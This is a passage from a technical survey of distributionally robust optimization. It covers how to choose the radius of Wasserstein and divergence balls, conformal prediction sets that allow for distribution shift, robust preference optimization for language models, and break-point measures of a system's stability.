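To find the radius, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a theorem of Fournier and Guillin on how fast an empirical distribution approaches its source in type-1 Wasserstein distance. The theorem requires light tails: for some $a>1$, the expectation of $e^{\lVert z\rVert^a}$ under P must be finite. This is true of all bounded data and false of many financial losses. Let $d$ be the dimension, the number of measurements that describe a case. For $\varepsilon\le1$ and $d\ne2$,

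$$\Pr\{W_1(P,\hat P_n)\ge\varepsilon\}\;\le\;c_1\,e^{-c_2\,n\,\varepsilon^{\max(d,2)}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and the tails of P but not on $n$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\beta$ (5% for 95% confidence) and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the radius:

$$\varepsilon_n=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)}.$$

Raising the confidence level enlarges the radius only slightly, because the radius depends on $\beta$ only through a logarithm. In ten dimensions, going from 95% to 99.9% increases the radius by at most 9%. Shrinking the radius substantially takes much more data.

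| Dimension | Radius shrinks like | Data needed to halve it | What remains of it after a millionfold increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $n^{-1/2}$, with a logarithmic correction | a little over 4 times as much | 0.1%, before the correction |
| 10 | $n^{-1/10}$ | 1,024 times as much | 25% |
| 100 | $n^{-1/100}$ | about $10^{30}$ times as much | 87% |

The rate changes at two dimensions because there are two sources of error, and which is larger depends on the dimension. Random sampling puts slightly too many points in some regions and too few in others, an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. The points also leave gaps between them, with widths of order $n^{-1/d}$. The first error is larger in one dimension, and the error from the gaps is larger above two. In two dimensions they are of the same order, which produces the logarithm.

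The gaps result from geometry, so a better proof cannot remove them. Let P be uniform on a 100-dimensional cube with side 1, and let the distance between two cases be their largest difference in any coordinate. A single point at the centre of the cube is at Wasserstein distance 0.495 from P. With a million points, the distance is still at least 0.431, however they are placed. The cases within 0.43 of a given point fill only $0.86^{100}$ of the cube, less than three ten-millionths, so a million points leave over 70% of the cube farther away than that. A ball centred on a million-point sample therefore needs a radius of at least 0.431 to contain P, and the Lipschitz bound then adds at least 43% of the most that the loss could vary across the cube.

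The same thing happens well beyond cubes. Kuhn and colleagues point out in the 2019 tutorial that a distribution on $n$ points cannot in general approach P faster than $n^{-1/d}$, and that a random sample already achieves this rate. Samples of real data often converge faster than the formula suggests, since photographs, for example, fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. But to use a smaller dimension in the formula, a developer has to know what it is.

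Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn do not recommend using their own formula in practice. The provable constants are loose, so the ball contains P far more often than 95% of the time. The formula uses the number of data points but not their values. The worst-case risk may also bound the true risk even when P lies outside the ball.

### Smaller balls

That last observation suggests that the ball doesn't need to contain P. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy replaced that condition with a weaker one, in a rule that Gao (2020) describes in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. With high probability, the ball must contain at least one distribution that shares an optimal decision with P, even if the two differ in every other way.

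An example shows how much smaller this makes the radius. Suppose each case consists of 100 measurements, and the decision is a single guess at all of them, with the squared Euclidean distance between guess and case as the loss. The best guess is the mean of P, so the ball only needs to contain some distribution with that mean. Shifting every data point by the difference between the true mean and the sample mean produces such a distribution, and no distribution with the true mean is closer to the data. If the measurements are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, a radius of 0.112 is enough for 95% of samples of 10,000 cases. A ball that contained P itself would need a radius of more than 7, wherever the data points fell.

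For a fixed dimension, the radius under this rule shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Gao objects that this result is asymptotic. It holds as the sample size goes to infinity with the dimension fixed, but people use robust methods mostly when they have few data and many dimensions. The rule also gives a confidence region for the best decision rather than a certificate. Knowing that the ball contains a distribution whose optimal decision is also optimal under P does not by itself bound the loss under P.

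Gao supplies a bound on the loss that holds at finite sample sizes. For Wasserstein distances between type 1 and type 2, with a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors, it holds with high probability for all candidate systems at once:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\text{loss}]\;\le\;\text{worst-case risk over the ball around }\hat P_n\;+\;\text{a remainder of order }1/n.$$

This avoids the dimension because the radius only has to cover the error in the average loss. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, $W_1(P,\hat P_n)$ is the largest gap between a function's average under P and its average on the sample, over all functions with slope at most 1. One such function is the distance to the nearest data point, which averages zero on the sample and more than 7 under P in the example above. By contrast, the sample average of one fixed, well-behaved loss is off by about $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension,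 and Gao proves that the size of the error depends on how steeply the loss varies. For small balls, the worst-case risk is roughly the average loss plus the radius times that steepness, so a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ is enough to cover the error.

Gao extends the argument from one loss to a whole class of candidate systems, but the guarantee weakens as the class gets richer. A rich class can include a network that has memorized its training cases, whose loss may be close to the distance to the nearest data point, low on the sample and high everywhere else. The theorem also needs conditions on P. Within those limits, it covers inventory decisions with forecasts, linear prediction, portfolio choice and some neural networks trained with a penalty on slopes.

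In the 100-measurement example, the ball with the smaller radius, 0.112, never contains P, so the condition "if Q lies in the ball" is false even if nothing changes between training and deployment. Gao's theorem can still bound the loss in such a case because the data came from P, but it gives no bound for other distributions outside the ball.

### Empirical likelihood

A divergence ball may exclude P however large its radius. A KL ball around $\hat P_n$, for example, contains only reweightings of the data, so it never contains a continuous P. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn count this as an argument for Wasserstein balls.

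Divergence balls can still have a statistically sensible radius. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, connect them with *empirical likelihood*, a method that the statistician Art Owen developed for drawing confidence intervals without assuming a family of distributions. For each possible value of the true mean loss, one finds the reweighting Q of the data that has this mean and the smallest divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_n,Q)$. Under standard conditions, $2n$ times that divergence, taken at the true mean, approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, whose 95th percentile is 3.84. A ball of radius

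$$\rho_n=\frac{3.84}{2n}$$

therefore contains, in about 95% of large samples, some reweighting with the same mean loss as P. The worst-case risk over the ball is the upper end of the confidence interval. Putting $\rho_n$ into the small-radius formula gives the mean loss plus $1.96$ standard deviations divided by $\sqrt n$, which is the interval in every introductory textbook. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, credit Lam with showing more generally how suitably calibrated divergence balls recover such classical guarantees.

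For the system with 100 failures in 10,000 test cases, the radius is 0.00019 nats and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.2%, compared with the 2.2% from Hoeffding's inequality. The limit is lower because it uses the observed variance, which is small when failures are rare. But it relies on an approximation that can be poor when the sample contains only a few failures, while Hoeffding's bound is valid for any number of cases. Neither limit depends on the dimension of the cases.

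### Choosing the radius on held-out data

In practice, people mostly don't use the formulas to set the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise choosing it by cross-validation or the bootstrap, and Gao describes cross-validation as the common choice. In cross-validation, the developer divides the data into parts, trains on all but one part with several candidate radii, measures the loss on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The developer then chooses the radius with the lowest average loss. The bootstrap draws new samples of the same size from the data, with replacement, to see how much the results vary from sample to sample. Cross-validation selects the radius that leads to good decisions, so that radius has no particular confidence level.

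Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, set the radius by checking how often the certificate holds. In their simulations, a buyer orders stock in advance at a cost of 1 per unit and pays 20 for each unit of unmet demand. They divide 500 held-out outcomes into 50 batches of ten. For each candidate radius, they compute the robust order and its certificate, then count the batches whose average loss is no higher than the certificate. They keep the smallest radius for which at least 45 of the 50 batches pass. If no candidate meets that threshold, they double the largest radius until one does.

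This method is attractive because it tests the number that the user will rely on, without any constants or any assumption about the dimension. Zhou and colleagues note that it tests whether the certificate covers the average of ten outcomes, which does not establish that the certificate covers the expected loss or that the ball contains the true distribution. The count is also fairly rough, since 45 successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 78% and 97%, even before allowing for the use of the same batches to select the radius. And 500 outcomes will probably include no example of a disaster that happens once in a thousand cases.

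They also show that a radius for estimation error need not vanish as data accumulate. They centre the ball on a forecasting model instead of on the raw data. If the model always predicts a bell curve but demand has a small second peak far to the right, refitting on more data brings the model closer to the best-fitting bell curve, which remains at some distance $\Delta$ from the truth. A ball that contains the truth must therefore keep a radius of at least $\Delta$ however much data is collected, even though the distribution of demand has not changed. Zhou and colleagues use held-out data to correct the forecast probabilities, for instance where outcomes exceed the model's 90th percentile too often, and prove that the necessary radius can then shrink to zero.

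### Sampling error and shift

This view makes a strong case for DRO as a remedy for overfitting, but a weak one for DRO as a remedy for distribution shift. Li and colleagues object that most existing bounds require a radius that shrinks to zero as data accumulate, which makes DRO "a tool for mitigating overfitting" rather than a way to handle appreciable shifts.

The photograph example shows that a radius chosen to cover sampling error can be far too small to cover drift. When the share of night pictures doubles from 5% to 10%, the deployment distribution lies at least 0.017 nats from P, with the arguments in the order that empirical likelihood uses. With 10,000 test cases, the radius is 0.00019, and the distance is nearly 90 times that. The radius can cover this shift only if the developer has about 115 test cases or fewer. More testing therefore removes the protection against night pictures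 without making them any less likely. Cross-validation and held-out batches do not help if the held-out cases also come from P.

Blanchet and colleagues list overfitting and shift as separate problems, both of which DRO can address, so a defender can fairly say that the sampling rule was only ever meant for the former. The two allowances can also be added. Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality,

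$$W_1(Q,\hat P_n)\le W_1(Q,P)+W_1(P,\hat P_n),$$

so a ball whose radius is the sampling radius plus an allowance for shift contains Q whenever the allowance is sufficient and P lies within the sampling radius. In high dimensions this is a poor bargain, because the sampling term alone may take up most of the space, as it does in the cube.

Fresh data from deployment can keep the radius from vanishing. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues used power outage records from a utility in Indianapolis. They applied a multiplier to each method's radius and adjusted it every month, aiming for the certificate to hold 90% of the time over the previous twelve months. If the certificate had held only 80% of the time, the multiplier rose by 1, and if it had held every time, the multiplier fell by 0.11. The radius therefore responds to change, but it grows only after certificates have failed, so this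 approach suits slow changes and losses that the operator can tolerate a few times.

Azizian and others (2023) give a better reply by studying how the dual of the Wasserstein problem concentrates. According to Li and colleagues, the resulting bounds allow a radius that does not vanish and give robustness to shift without depending on the dimension. The form of the dual suggests why this should work. For a fixed multiplier $\gamma$, the dual is $\gamma\varepsilon$ plus the average, over the cases in the data, of the highest penalized loss reachable from each. If losses are bounded, that average lies within about $n^{-1/2}$ of its expectation under P, in any dimension. A bound that holds for all multipliers and all candidate systems at once is somewhat looser, but the worst-case risk over a ball around the data can still be a good estimate of the worst-case risk over a ball of the same radius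 around P, even when the radius is large.

This separates the two purposes the radius serves in the sampling view. For the heating controller, a developer could keep the radius at 2 degrees while using more days of data to estimate the worst-case waste more precisely. Li and colleagues also bound the excess loss under a particular shifted target. The sample from P does not determine the size of the shift in either case.

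## The view that the radius is a stated allowance for shift

If we cannot tell from a sample from P how far the deployment distribution will lie from P, somebody has to state an allowance. People who hold this view regard that as ordinary engineering. A bridge designer cannot know which lorries will cross in thirty years, so they declare a load and build for it, and the owner posts the weight limit.

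The case for this view starts from the claim that some shift is almost certain. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites new test sets that other researchers built for two standard image collections. Although those researchers carefully followed the original instructions, published classifiers were less accurate on the new sets. An analyst who relies on an ordinary held-out test in effect declares a radius of zero, which is almost certainly too small. A positive radius may also be too small, but others can dispute it. A hospital buying a diagnostic system can compare the declared radius with the differences in its own data from year to year, and ask for a larger one. If the system later fails too often, investigators can also tell whether the certificate was faulty or the deployment distribution lay outside the ball.

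The comparison with bridges makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because a lorry is easy to weigh but no instrument displays a chi-square distance. Few people have a sense of whether a distance of 0.1 is large. Supporters of this view therefore try to estimate how much shift to allow for from past shifts, or from differences within the data they have.

### Prediction sets with a margin for shift

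Cauchois and colleagues apply the idea to *prediction sets*. Given a photograph, the system returns a set of labels, such as "cat or dog", instead of a single label. The *coverage* is the probability that the set contains the correct label. If a miss counts as a loss of 1, a lower bound on coverage is a certificate for the 0–1 loss.

The standard construction, *split conformal prediction*, uses labelled validation cases that played no part in training. Each case gets a score for how badly its correct label fits the model's output, for example minus the logarithm of the model's probability for that label. For 95% coverage, the developer sets a threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores, with a small correction for sample size. For each new photograph, the system returns every label whose score is no higher than this threshold. The score of a new case from P is equally likely to take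 any rank among the validation scores, so the set contains the correct label at least 95% of the time, even if the model is bad, though a bad model will return large sets.

This argument fails when the new case comes from a different distribution. To allow for shift, suppose that a threshold misses a share $m$ of cases under P. Every case is then either covered or missed, and the two-label argument from the 1% example applies. Over a chi-square ball of radius $\rho$, the highest miss rate is

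$$m+\sqrt{\rho\,m(1-m)},$$

as long as this does not exceed 1. The developer raises the threshold until the expression equals 5%. The whole search over distributions therefore reduces to reading off a different percentile of the same list of scores. For 95% coverage, the developer uses the 96.8th percentile at a radius of 0.01, the 98.6th at 0.1 and the 99.8th at 1.

The adjusted percentile depends on $f$, the radius and the desired coverage, but not on the model or P. Cauchois and colleagues prove this for KL, chi-square and every other divergence whose $f$ grows faster than linearly. With $n$ validation cases, the guaranteed coverage falls short of the target by a term of order $1/n$, and a slightly higher percentile removes the shortfall.

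They also prove that coverage degrades gradually if the declared radius is too small. In the chi-square formula, the extra misses grow with the square root of the distance, so if Q lies four times as far from P as the developer declared, the extra misses at most double. Coverage is still at least 90%, apart from the small sampling term.

### Estimating the radius from variation within the data

Cauchois and colleagues choose the radius by looking for parts of the validation data on which the model does badly. If the data mix several subpopulations and the prediction sets cover each of them, coverage should hold when the proportions change. They also see no reason to expect future data to differ from the present data by less than parts of the present data differ from each other.

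The subpopulations usually have no names, so the procedure searches for them among *slabs*, which are groups of cases where some weighted sum of the input features lies between two limits.

1. Draw a random direction, meaning a set of weights for the features, and sort the validation cases by the weighted sum.
2. Among all slabs that hold at least a set share of the cases, say a third, find the one with the lowest coverage.
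3. Repeat this for many directions, and find the smallest threshold at which even the worst slab reaches 95% coverage in at least 95% of the directions.
4. Find the radius whose adjusted percentile gives that threshold.

If the threshold from step 3 covers 98% of all validation cases, for example, the chi-square radius is $0.03^2/(0.02\times0.98)\approx0.046$.

A faster version uses half of the validation data to fit a linear regression of the scores on the features. The regression gives a direction in which the scores rise, so the method does not sample directions. It then uses the other half of the data to check only the slabs along that direction.

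The procedure protects the slabs by raising the threshold, then reports the radius of the ball that would have required the same threshold. The radius therefore measures how unevenly the model performs across the data. A model that performs equally well everywhere gets a radius near zero, even if its users are about to change completely. The radius is not the distance from P to the worst slab. A slab that holds a third of the cases gives them a weight of 3 and all other cases a weight of 0, so it lies at a chi-square distance of 2 from P, far outside a ball of radius 0.046.

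The slabs also change only the mix of inputs, not the relation between input and label. Cauchois and colleagues prove that the regression finds the worst direction by assuming that one direction is the worst at every threshold and that the inputs are symmetrically distributed after rescaling. They call these assumptions strong, and they describe their way of estimating plausible shift as "well-motivated, but still heuristic". At the end of the paper, they list the right level of robustness as perhaps the most glaring open question.

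### Results on re-collected images

The main experiments use a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Cauchois and colleagues trained it on 70% of each original collection, set the thresholds on the other 30%, and tested the prediction sets on images other researchers collected later. The new test set has 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, and 10,000 for ImageNet, a much larger collection.

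| Test set | Target coverage | Coverage of standard conformal sets |
|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 images | 95% | 88% |
| New ImageNet images | 90% | 80% |

The robust sets had higher coverage on both, whether the radius came from random directions, from the regression, or from a classifier that separates high scores from low ones. They were not much larger than the standard sets. Cauchois and colleagues find the agreement between the three methods notable, because the structure each method assumes is unlikely to match how the new images came about.

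The miss rates also give a lower bound on the size of the shift. By the data-processing inequality, a rise from 5% to 12% requires a chi-square distance of at least 0.10, and a rise from 10% to 20% requires at least 0.11. If a developer had declared a radius of 0.05, it would have been too small for either collection, even though the people who gathered the new data were trying to reproduce the old.

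A second experiment fixes the radius in advance. Cauchois and colleagues took nine standard regression data sets and reweighted the test cases along the direction in which the inputs vary most. They set the radius to 0.01, roughly the median chi-square distance that this reweighting produced. On five data sets, the average coverage of standard conformal sets fell below 95%, while that of the robust sets stayed above it. The distance was between 0.02 and 0.05 for four of these data sets and 3.65 for the fifth, so the robust sets kept their coverage outside the declared ball. This can happen because coverage depends only on the scores, which may barely change even when the inputs change a great deal. The robust sets did less well on some of the other data sets. The median is also an odd choice of radius, since about half of the shifts exceed it.

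### Stating how likely each feature is to shift

A single radius treats every kind of change alike, although people often know which parts of their data are unreliable. Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, give the example of surveys used to predict the risk of homelessness. If an agency rephrases a question, the answers change but the respondents' risk of homelessness does not. In their method, the adversary uses up less of the radius by changing answers that are likely to shift than by changing others. The method applies to logistic regression, a simple and widely used model for yes-or-no outcomes, and does not let the adversary change the outcomes.

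For each numerical feature, an expert or past data supply a probability $c$ that the shift in a case stays within $\pm u$. Sun and colleagues then assume that shifts follow a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The cost of moving the feature by one unit becomes

$$\frac{-\log(1-c)}{u}.$$

If a reported income has a 90% chance of staying within €100 of its old value, the cost of moving it is 0.023 per euro. If the chance is only 60%, the cost is 0.009 per euro, so the adversary can move the less reliable income two and a half times as far for the same total cost. For a feature with $K$ categories that keeps its value with probability $c$, the cost of changing the value is $\log\big(c(K-1)/(1-c)\big)$.

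These costs give the radius a meaning that an expert can discuss. Under the assumed model, moving a case by a distance $d$ is $e^{-d}$ times as likely as not moving it. Sun and colleagues set the Wasserstein radius to $\varepsilon=-\log\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\theta=0.5$, the radius is 0.69, and the ball contains the shifts whose moves are at least half as likely as no move, taking the geometric mean over all cases.

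Sun and colleagues tested the method on 13 public data sets, with 5,000 randomly perturbed test sets for each configuration. They compared it with a robust model that gives every feature the same weight and chooses its radius by cross-validation. Their method reduced the average calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, by up to 36%, and the error on the worst of the 5,000 test sets by up to 42%. A very small radius gave little protection, and a very large one made the model too cautious.

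The perturbations came from the same model of shift that set the costs, while the competitor's cross-validation used only unshifted data. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of having correct information about the shift. Sun and colleagues report that their model still performed well when the stated probabilities were off by up to 0.2. The experimental result also doesn't depend on the certificate. Under the Laplace model, a case moves by an average distance of 1 for each numerical feature, which is more than the largest radius they tried, so the perturbed data were not guaranteed to lie inside the ball.

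### What a wrong radius costs

A bridge that can bear ten times the expected traffic costs more than it should, and the same is true of a large radius. Li and colleagues work out this trade-off for a system trained on a Wasserstein ball. They ask how much its expected loss under Q exceeds the lowest loss that any candidate system could achieve there. With high probability, and for losses with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, the excess is no more than the sum of four terms:

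- $L$ times the Wasserstein distance from Q to the nearest distribution in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around P;
- a penalty for caution, which is the amount by which the worst-case risk over that ball exceeds the ordinary risk, for the system that is best under P;
- the lowest achievable loss under P minus the lowest achievable loss under Q;
- a sampling error of order $n^{-1/2}$.

The radius affects only the first two terms. The first term shrinks as the ball covers more of the shift, and it reaches zero once the ball contains Q. The penalty keeps growing with the radius as long as a larger ball would include a worse distribution.

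Suppose the money wasted by any candidate heating controller changes by at most €3 per degree, the best controller under P wastes €1 more for each degree of shift, and the climate shifts by 4 degrees.

| Radius | Uncovered shift | Penalty for caution | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | €12 | €0 | €12 |
| 2 degrees | €6 | €2 | €8 |
| 4 degrees | €0 | €4 | €4 |
| 8 degrees | €0 | €8 | €8 |

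The bound is lowest when the radius equals the true shift. But if the best controller under P were as sensitive as the worst candidate, at €3 per degree, the sum would be €12 at every radius up to 4 degrees and would rise after that, so a positive radius would not lower it. Li and colleagues give an example of this kind, in which the robust decision is the same as the ordinary one for every radius below 1.

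The theorem also compares upper bounds rather than actual losses. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds the controller that is best under P, and a shift of 4 degrees cannot raise that controller's waste by more than €4 either. The bound of €12 at radius zero is loose because it uses the sensitivity of the worst candidate. Experiments are needed to determine whether robust training reduces the actual loss.

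Li and colleagues studied a shop that stocks two products. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. They had to restrict the ball to normal distributions with the original spread and a different mean, because in an unrestricted type-1 Wasserstein ball the radius changes the certificate but not the order. The worst case for each order in that ball is its average cost plus the same fixed amount, since extra demand costs the shop equally whatever it has ordered. So a developer can declare a large allowance, train on it, and get the same system that ordinary training would have produced.

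With the restricted ball, a larger radius leads the shop to order more of the second product. In 500 trials with a shift of known size and random direction, the robust order usually did better than the ordinary one because it avoided the most expensive shortages. When demand rose mainly for the first product, the robust order could do worse, and a radius several times too large made it much worse.

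Their other experiment involves ten shops that stock up in advance, and can later move goods between them or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand rose, and the robust plan used a radius that was too small, correct or too large. A radius that was too small generally still reduced total cost, since some extra stock is better than none. When advance orders cost only 5 per unit, a radius that was too large made the robust plan substantially more expensive than the ordinary one, because the shops had already stocked enough to make emergency orders almost unnecessary and further stock was waste. At an advance price of 20, the robust plan added stock more cautiously, and too large a radius did less harm. *Robust satisficing*, a rival method that starts from an acceptable loss instead of a radius, did better than the robust plan when the planner greatly underestimated the shift and advance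 orders were cheap.

### Allowances in the alignment of language models

Researchers have also used declared balls to train language models on human preferences. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), each training example is a prompt with two responses, one labelled as preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, measured against a reference model. The model's users may have different preferences from the people who labelled the data.

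In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) train against the worst-case distribution in a Wasserstein or KL ball around the joint distribution of the prompt, both responses and the label. The allowance for shift is therefore shared among new prompts, new kinds of response and new preferences. A KL ball around the data only reweights the recorded comparisons, so it excludes users who prefer the long answer to a prompt if every labeller preferred the short one.

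The algorithms do not use a radius directly. The KL version weights the comparisons by the exponential tilt, with a fixed temperature $\tau$ in place of the dual variable $\lambda$. The Wasserstein version adds a multiple of the root-mean-square slope of the loss at the data points. Xu and colleagues treat both the temperature and the multiple as settings to tune, rather than deriving them from a measured shift.

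A fixed temperature does not correspond to a fixed radius, because the weights depend on the spread of the losses, which changes during training. The temperature also varies widely between experiments. At a temperature of 1, a comparison whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 1.1 times the weight. At 0.005, the lowest value in the experiments, it gets 485 million times the weight, and under the formula nearly all of the training signal comes from the few comparisons with the highest losses.

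To simulate a change of taste, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on artificial preference labels that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then shifted the evaluation step by step towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mixture but declined steeply as the mixture changed. Performance stayed steady for both robust versions, which did better than DPO under the shift. The researchers also trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, scored by an automatic reward model. The robust versions scored higher than DPO on all five evaluation measures, three of which were not used in training.

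They also evaluated larger models on public benchmarks, with mixed results. For a model with eight billion parameters, the KL version at a temperature of 0.01 raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the multi-step reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. These benchmarks measure ability, so they are weak evidence about users with different tastes. The tests with shifted preferences all used reward models in place of people.

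Later work has mostly improved the statistical guarantees. Xu and colleagues proved that the error in the robust model's parameters shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) prove a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, which reduces this to four times as much data, and they extend the faster rate to the earlier methods. Their method draws new responses from the model in each round and fits the difference in reward between them. They also cover chi-square balls as well as the other two kinds. They report better results than the earlier robust methods on the emotion and reward-model tests, and on another data set about helpfulness and harmlessness.

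Both theorems describe how closely training approaches the robust optimum for a given radius, but they do not specify how large the radius should be. Sahu and Wells illustrate the problem with new users whose preferences do not overlap at all with those of the training population. If this description is taken literally, the new population lies outside every KL and chi-square ball.

### How far past shifts are a guide

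The methods in this section all depend on the next shift resembling something already known, such as the differences within present data or an expert's experience of how answers drift. A hospital with ten years of records may know very well how fast its patients are ageing, but it cannot use those records to predict how the system will perform once a new scanner arrives.

Some such assumption is unavoidable. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Sutter and others for the claim that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible without information beyond the training sample. For example, two hospitals might have identical training data, but after deployment nothing changes at the first, while half the patients at the second soon come from a group that barely appears in that data. Any rule that sets the radius from the training data alone gives both hospitals the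 same radius. If that radius is too small to cover the shift, the second hospital has no valid guarantee, and if it is large enough, it makes the first hospital's model more cautious than it needs to be.

A supporter of declared allowances can accept all this and reply that the load posted on a bridge also limits how people may use it, because the owner turns heavier lorries away. The hospital could likewise treat its certificate as void once it replaces the scanner, and retest the system before relying on it. The declared allowance would then be a condition of use, which protects patients only if somebody notices when it no longer holds.

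## The view that one should report the shift that breaks the system

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, argue that asking people to declare an allowance for shift makes them answer in the wrong units. A hospital manager who has no intuition for divergences can still say what error rate would be intolerable, and a logistics firm can say what cost would ruin it. The paper proposes that the analyst fix this loss and report the smallest shift that would produce it.

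### The stability measure

Let $R$ be the cost of a case drawn from P, and let $y$ be the lowest average cost that people would find intolerable. Namkoong and colleagues define the *stability* of the system as

$$I_y(P)=\inf_{Q}\big\{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P):\ \mathbb{E}_Q[R]\ge y\big\}.$$

This is the system's break point, measured in nats, and a higher number means a sturdier system. Like the worst case over a KL ball, it has a dual with one unknown:

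$$I_y(P)=\sup_{\lambda}\big\{\lambda y-\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda R}]\big\}.$$

The nearest distribution that breaks the system is an exponential tilt of P. A poor choice of $\lambda$ again gives a conservative result, making the system look more fragile than it is.

Suppose that costs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Most cases are then cheap, and about 5% cost more than 3. For $\lambda<1$, the expectation of $e^{\lambda R}$ is $1/(1-\lambda)$, so we maximize $\lambda y+\log(1-\lambda)$. The best value is $\lambda=1-1/y$, which gives

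$$I_y(P)=y-1-\log y.$$

If the firm cannot tolerate an average cost of 2, the break point is $2-1-\log 2\approx0.31$ nats. The nearest distribution with that average is exponential with mean 2, which is what P becomes if every cost doubles.

| Average cost | KL radius at which the worst case reaches it |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.09 nats |
| 2 | 0.31 nats |
| 3 | 0.90 nats |
| 5 | 2.39 nats |

An analyst who declares a radius of 0.31 nats obtains a worst-case cost of 2. Another who starts from a cost of 2 uses the same curve to obtain a break point of 0.31 nats. Both can guarantee that the average cost stays below 2 if Q lies less than 0.31 nats from P, and they differ only in which number someone has to supply first. Likewise, for the system that fails on 1% of cases, a KL certificate of 8% at a radius of 0.1 nats means that the break point for an 8% failure rate is 0.1 nats.

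### Estimating the break point

The analyst replaces the expectation in the dual with an average over $n$ observed costs and searches for the best $\lambda$. Namkoong and colleagues prove that the accuracy of this estimate depends on how far the threshold $y$ lies in the tail. For costs with a tail like that of the exponential example, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ when $y$ is below about twice the mean, and roughly like $n^{-1/y}$ when it is above. Halving the error takes about 16 times as much data at a threshold of 4, and about 1,000 times as much at a threshold of 10.

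They also prove that no estimator can do better across this class of distributions by more than logarithmic factors. A higher threshold requires a larger $\lambda$, which makes the average of $e^{\lambda R}$ depend almost entirely on the few largest costs in the sample. If the analyst doesn't know how fast the tail falls, the error may shrink only like $1/\log n$. Halving the error could then require going from 10,000 cases to 100 million.

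The estimate can also greatly overstate how much shift a system can tolerate. If the threshold exceeds every observed cost, no reweighting of the data can raise the average cost to the threshold, so the formula gives an infinite break point. A classifier with no errors in its test set would therefore appear to withstand any shift.

### Queues and doctor's visits

Namkoong and colleagues first tested the measure on a simulated queue with one server and three types of job, where a job's cost grows with the square of the time it spends in the system. They compared three ways of choosing the next job, which were a neural network trained in the simulator, an index rule, and first come, first served. For each waiting job, the index rule multiplies the rate at which the job's cost is rising by the speed at which the server handles that type of job, then serves the job with the highest product. They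 set the threshold at about twice the network's average cost.

| Scheduling rule | Average cost | Break point |
|---|---|---|
| Index rule | 1,904 | 0.236 nats |
| Neural network | 1,869 | 0.225 nats |
| First come, first served | 2,337 | 0.108 nats |

The network has a slightly lower average cost but is slightly more fragile. The break points differ by only 5%, but the gap widens at higher thresholds. The researchers then simulated five changes, including a sudden surge in arrivals and a gradual slowing of service. The index rule performed better than the network, even though it still used the original service speeds.

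Their other experiment used the US National Health Interview Survey. Taking the position of an analyst in 2015, they trained three models to predict whether a low-income person had seen a doctor in the previous two weeks. They let the distribution of only ten variables shift, such as employment and the number of home visits by health workers, and held the distribution of everything else fixed given those ten. The threshold was an error rate of 44%, about three times the test error.

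This restriction is necessary for the comparison because, with 0–1 loss and no limit on the kind of shift, the break point depends only on the test error, as the 1% example showed. It would then rank the models exactly as the test error does. The last column below shows the break point calculated from the test error alone, without the restriction.

| Model | Test error | Break point, ten variables shift | Break point, anything shifts |
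|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.9% | 0.64 nats | 0.244 nats |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 nats | 0.240 nats |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 nats | 0.234 nats |

On survey data from later years, up to 2018, LightGBM became much less accurate while the other two models stayed about as accurate as before. The researchers found that LightGBM relied too heavily on home visits, whose distribution had changed a great deal. The measure therefore revealed a weakness that the test error had missed. It was less successful with the other two models, since logistic regression had a much higher break point than the random forest but did no better in later years.

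### The s-value of a finding

A break point can also describe a scientific finding. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, look for the smallest shift that brings an estimated effect $\theta$ to zero, beyond which its sign could change. They report

$$s=\sup_{Q:\ \theta(Q)=0} e^{-\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)}.$$

An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift could erase the effect, and an s-value of 0 means that no shift of finite KL divergence could. If the effect is the mean $\mu$ of a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $s=e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$. This formula does not depend on the sample size, so collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but does not change how large a shift is needed to erase the effect.

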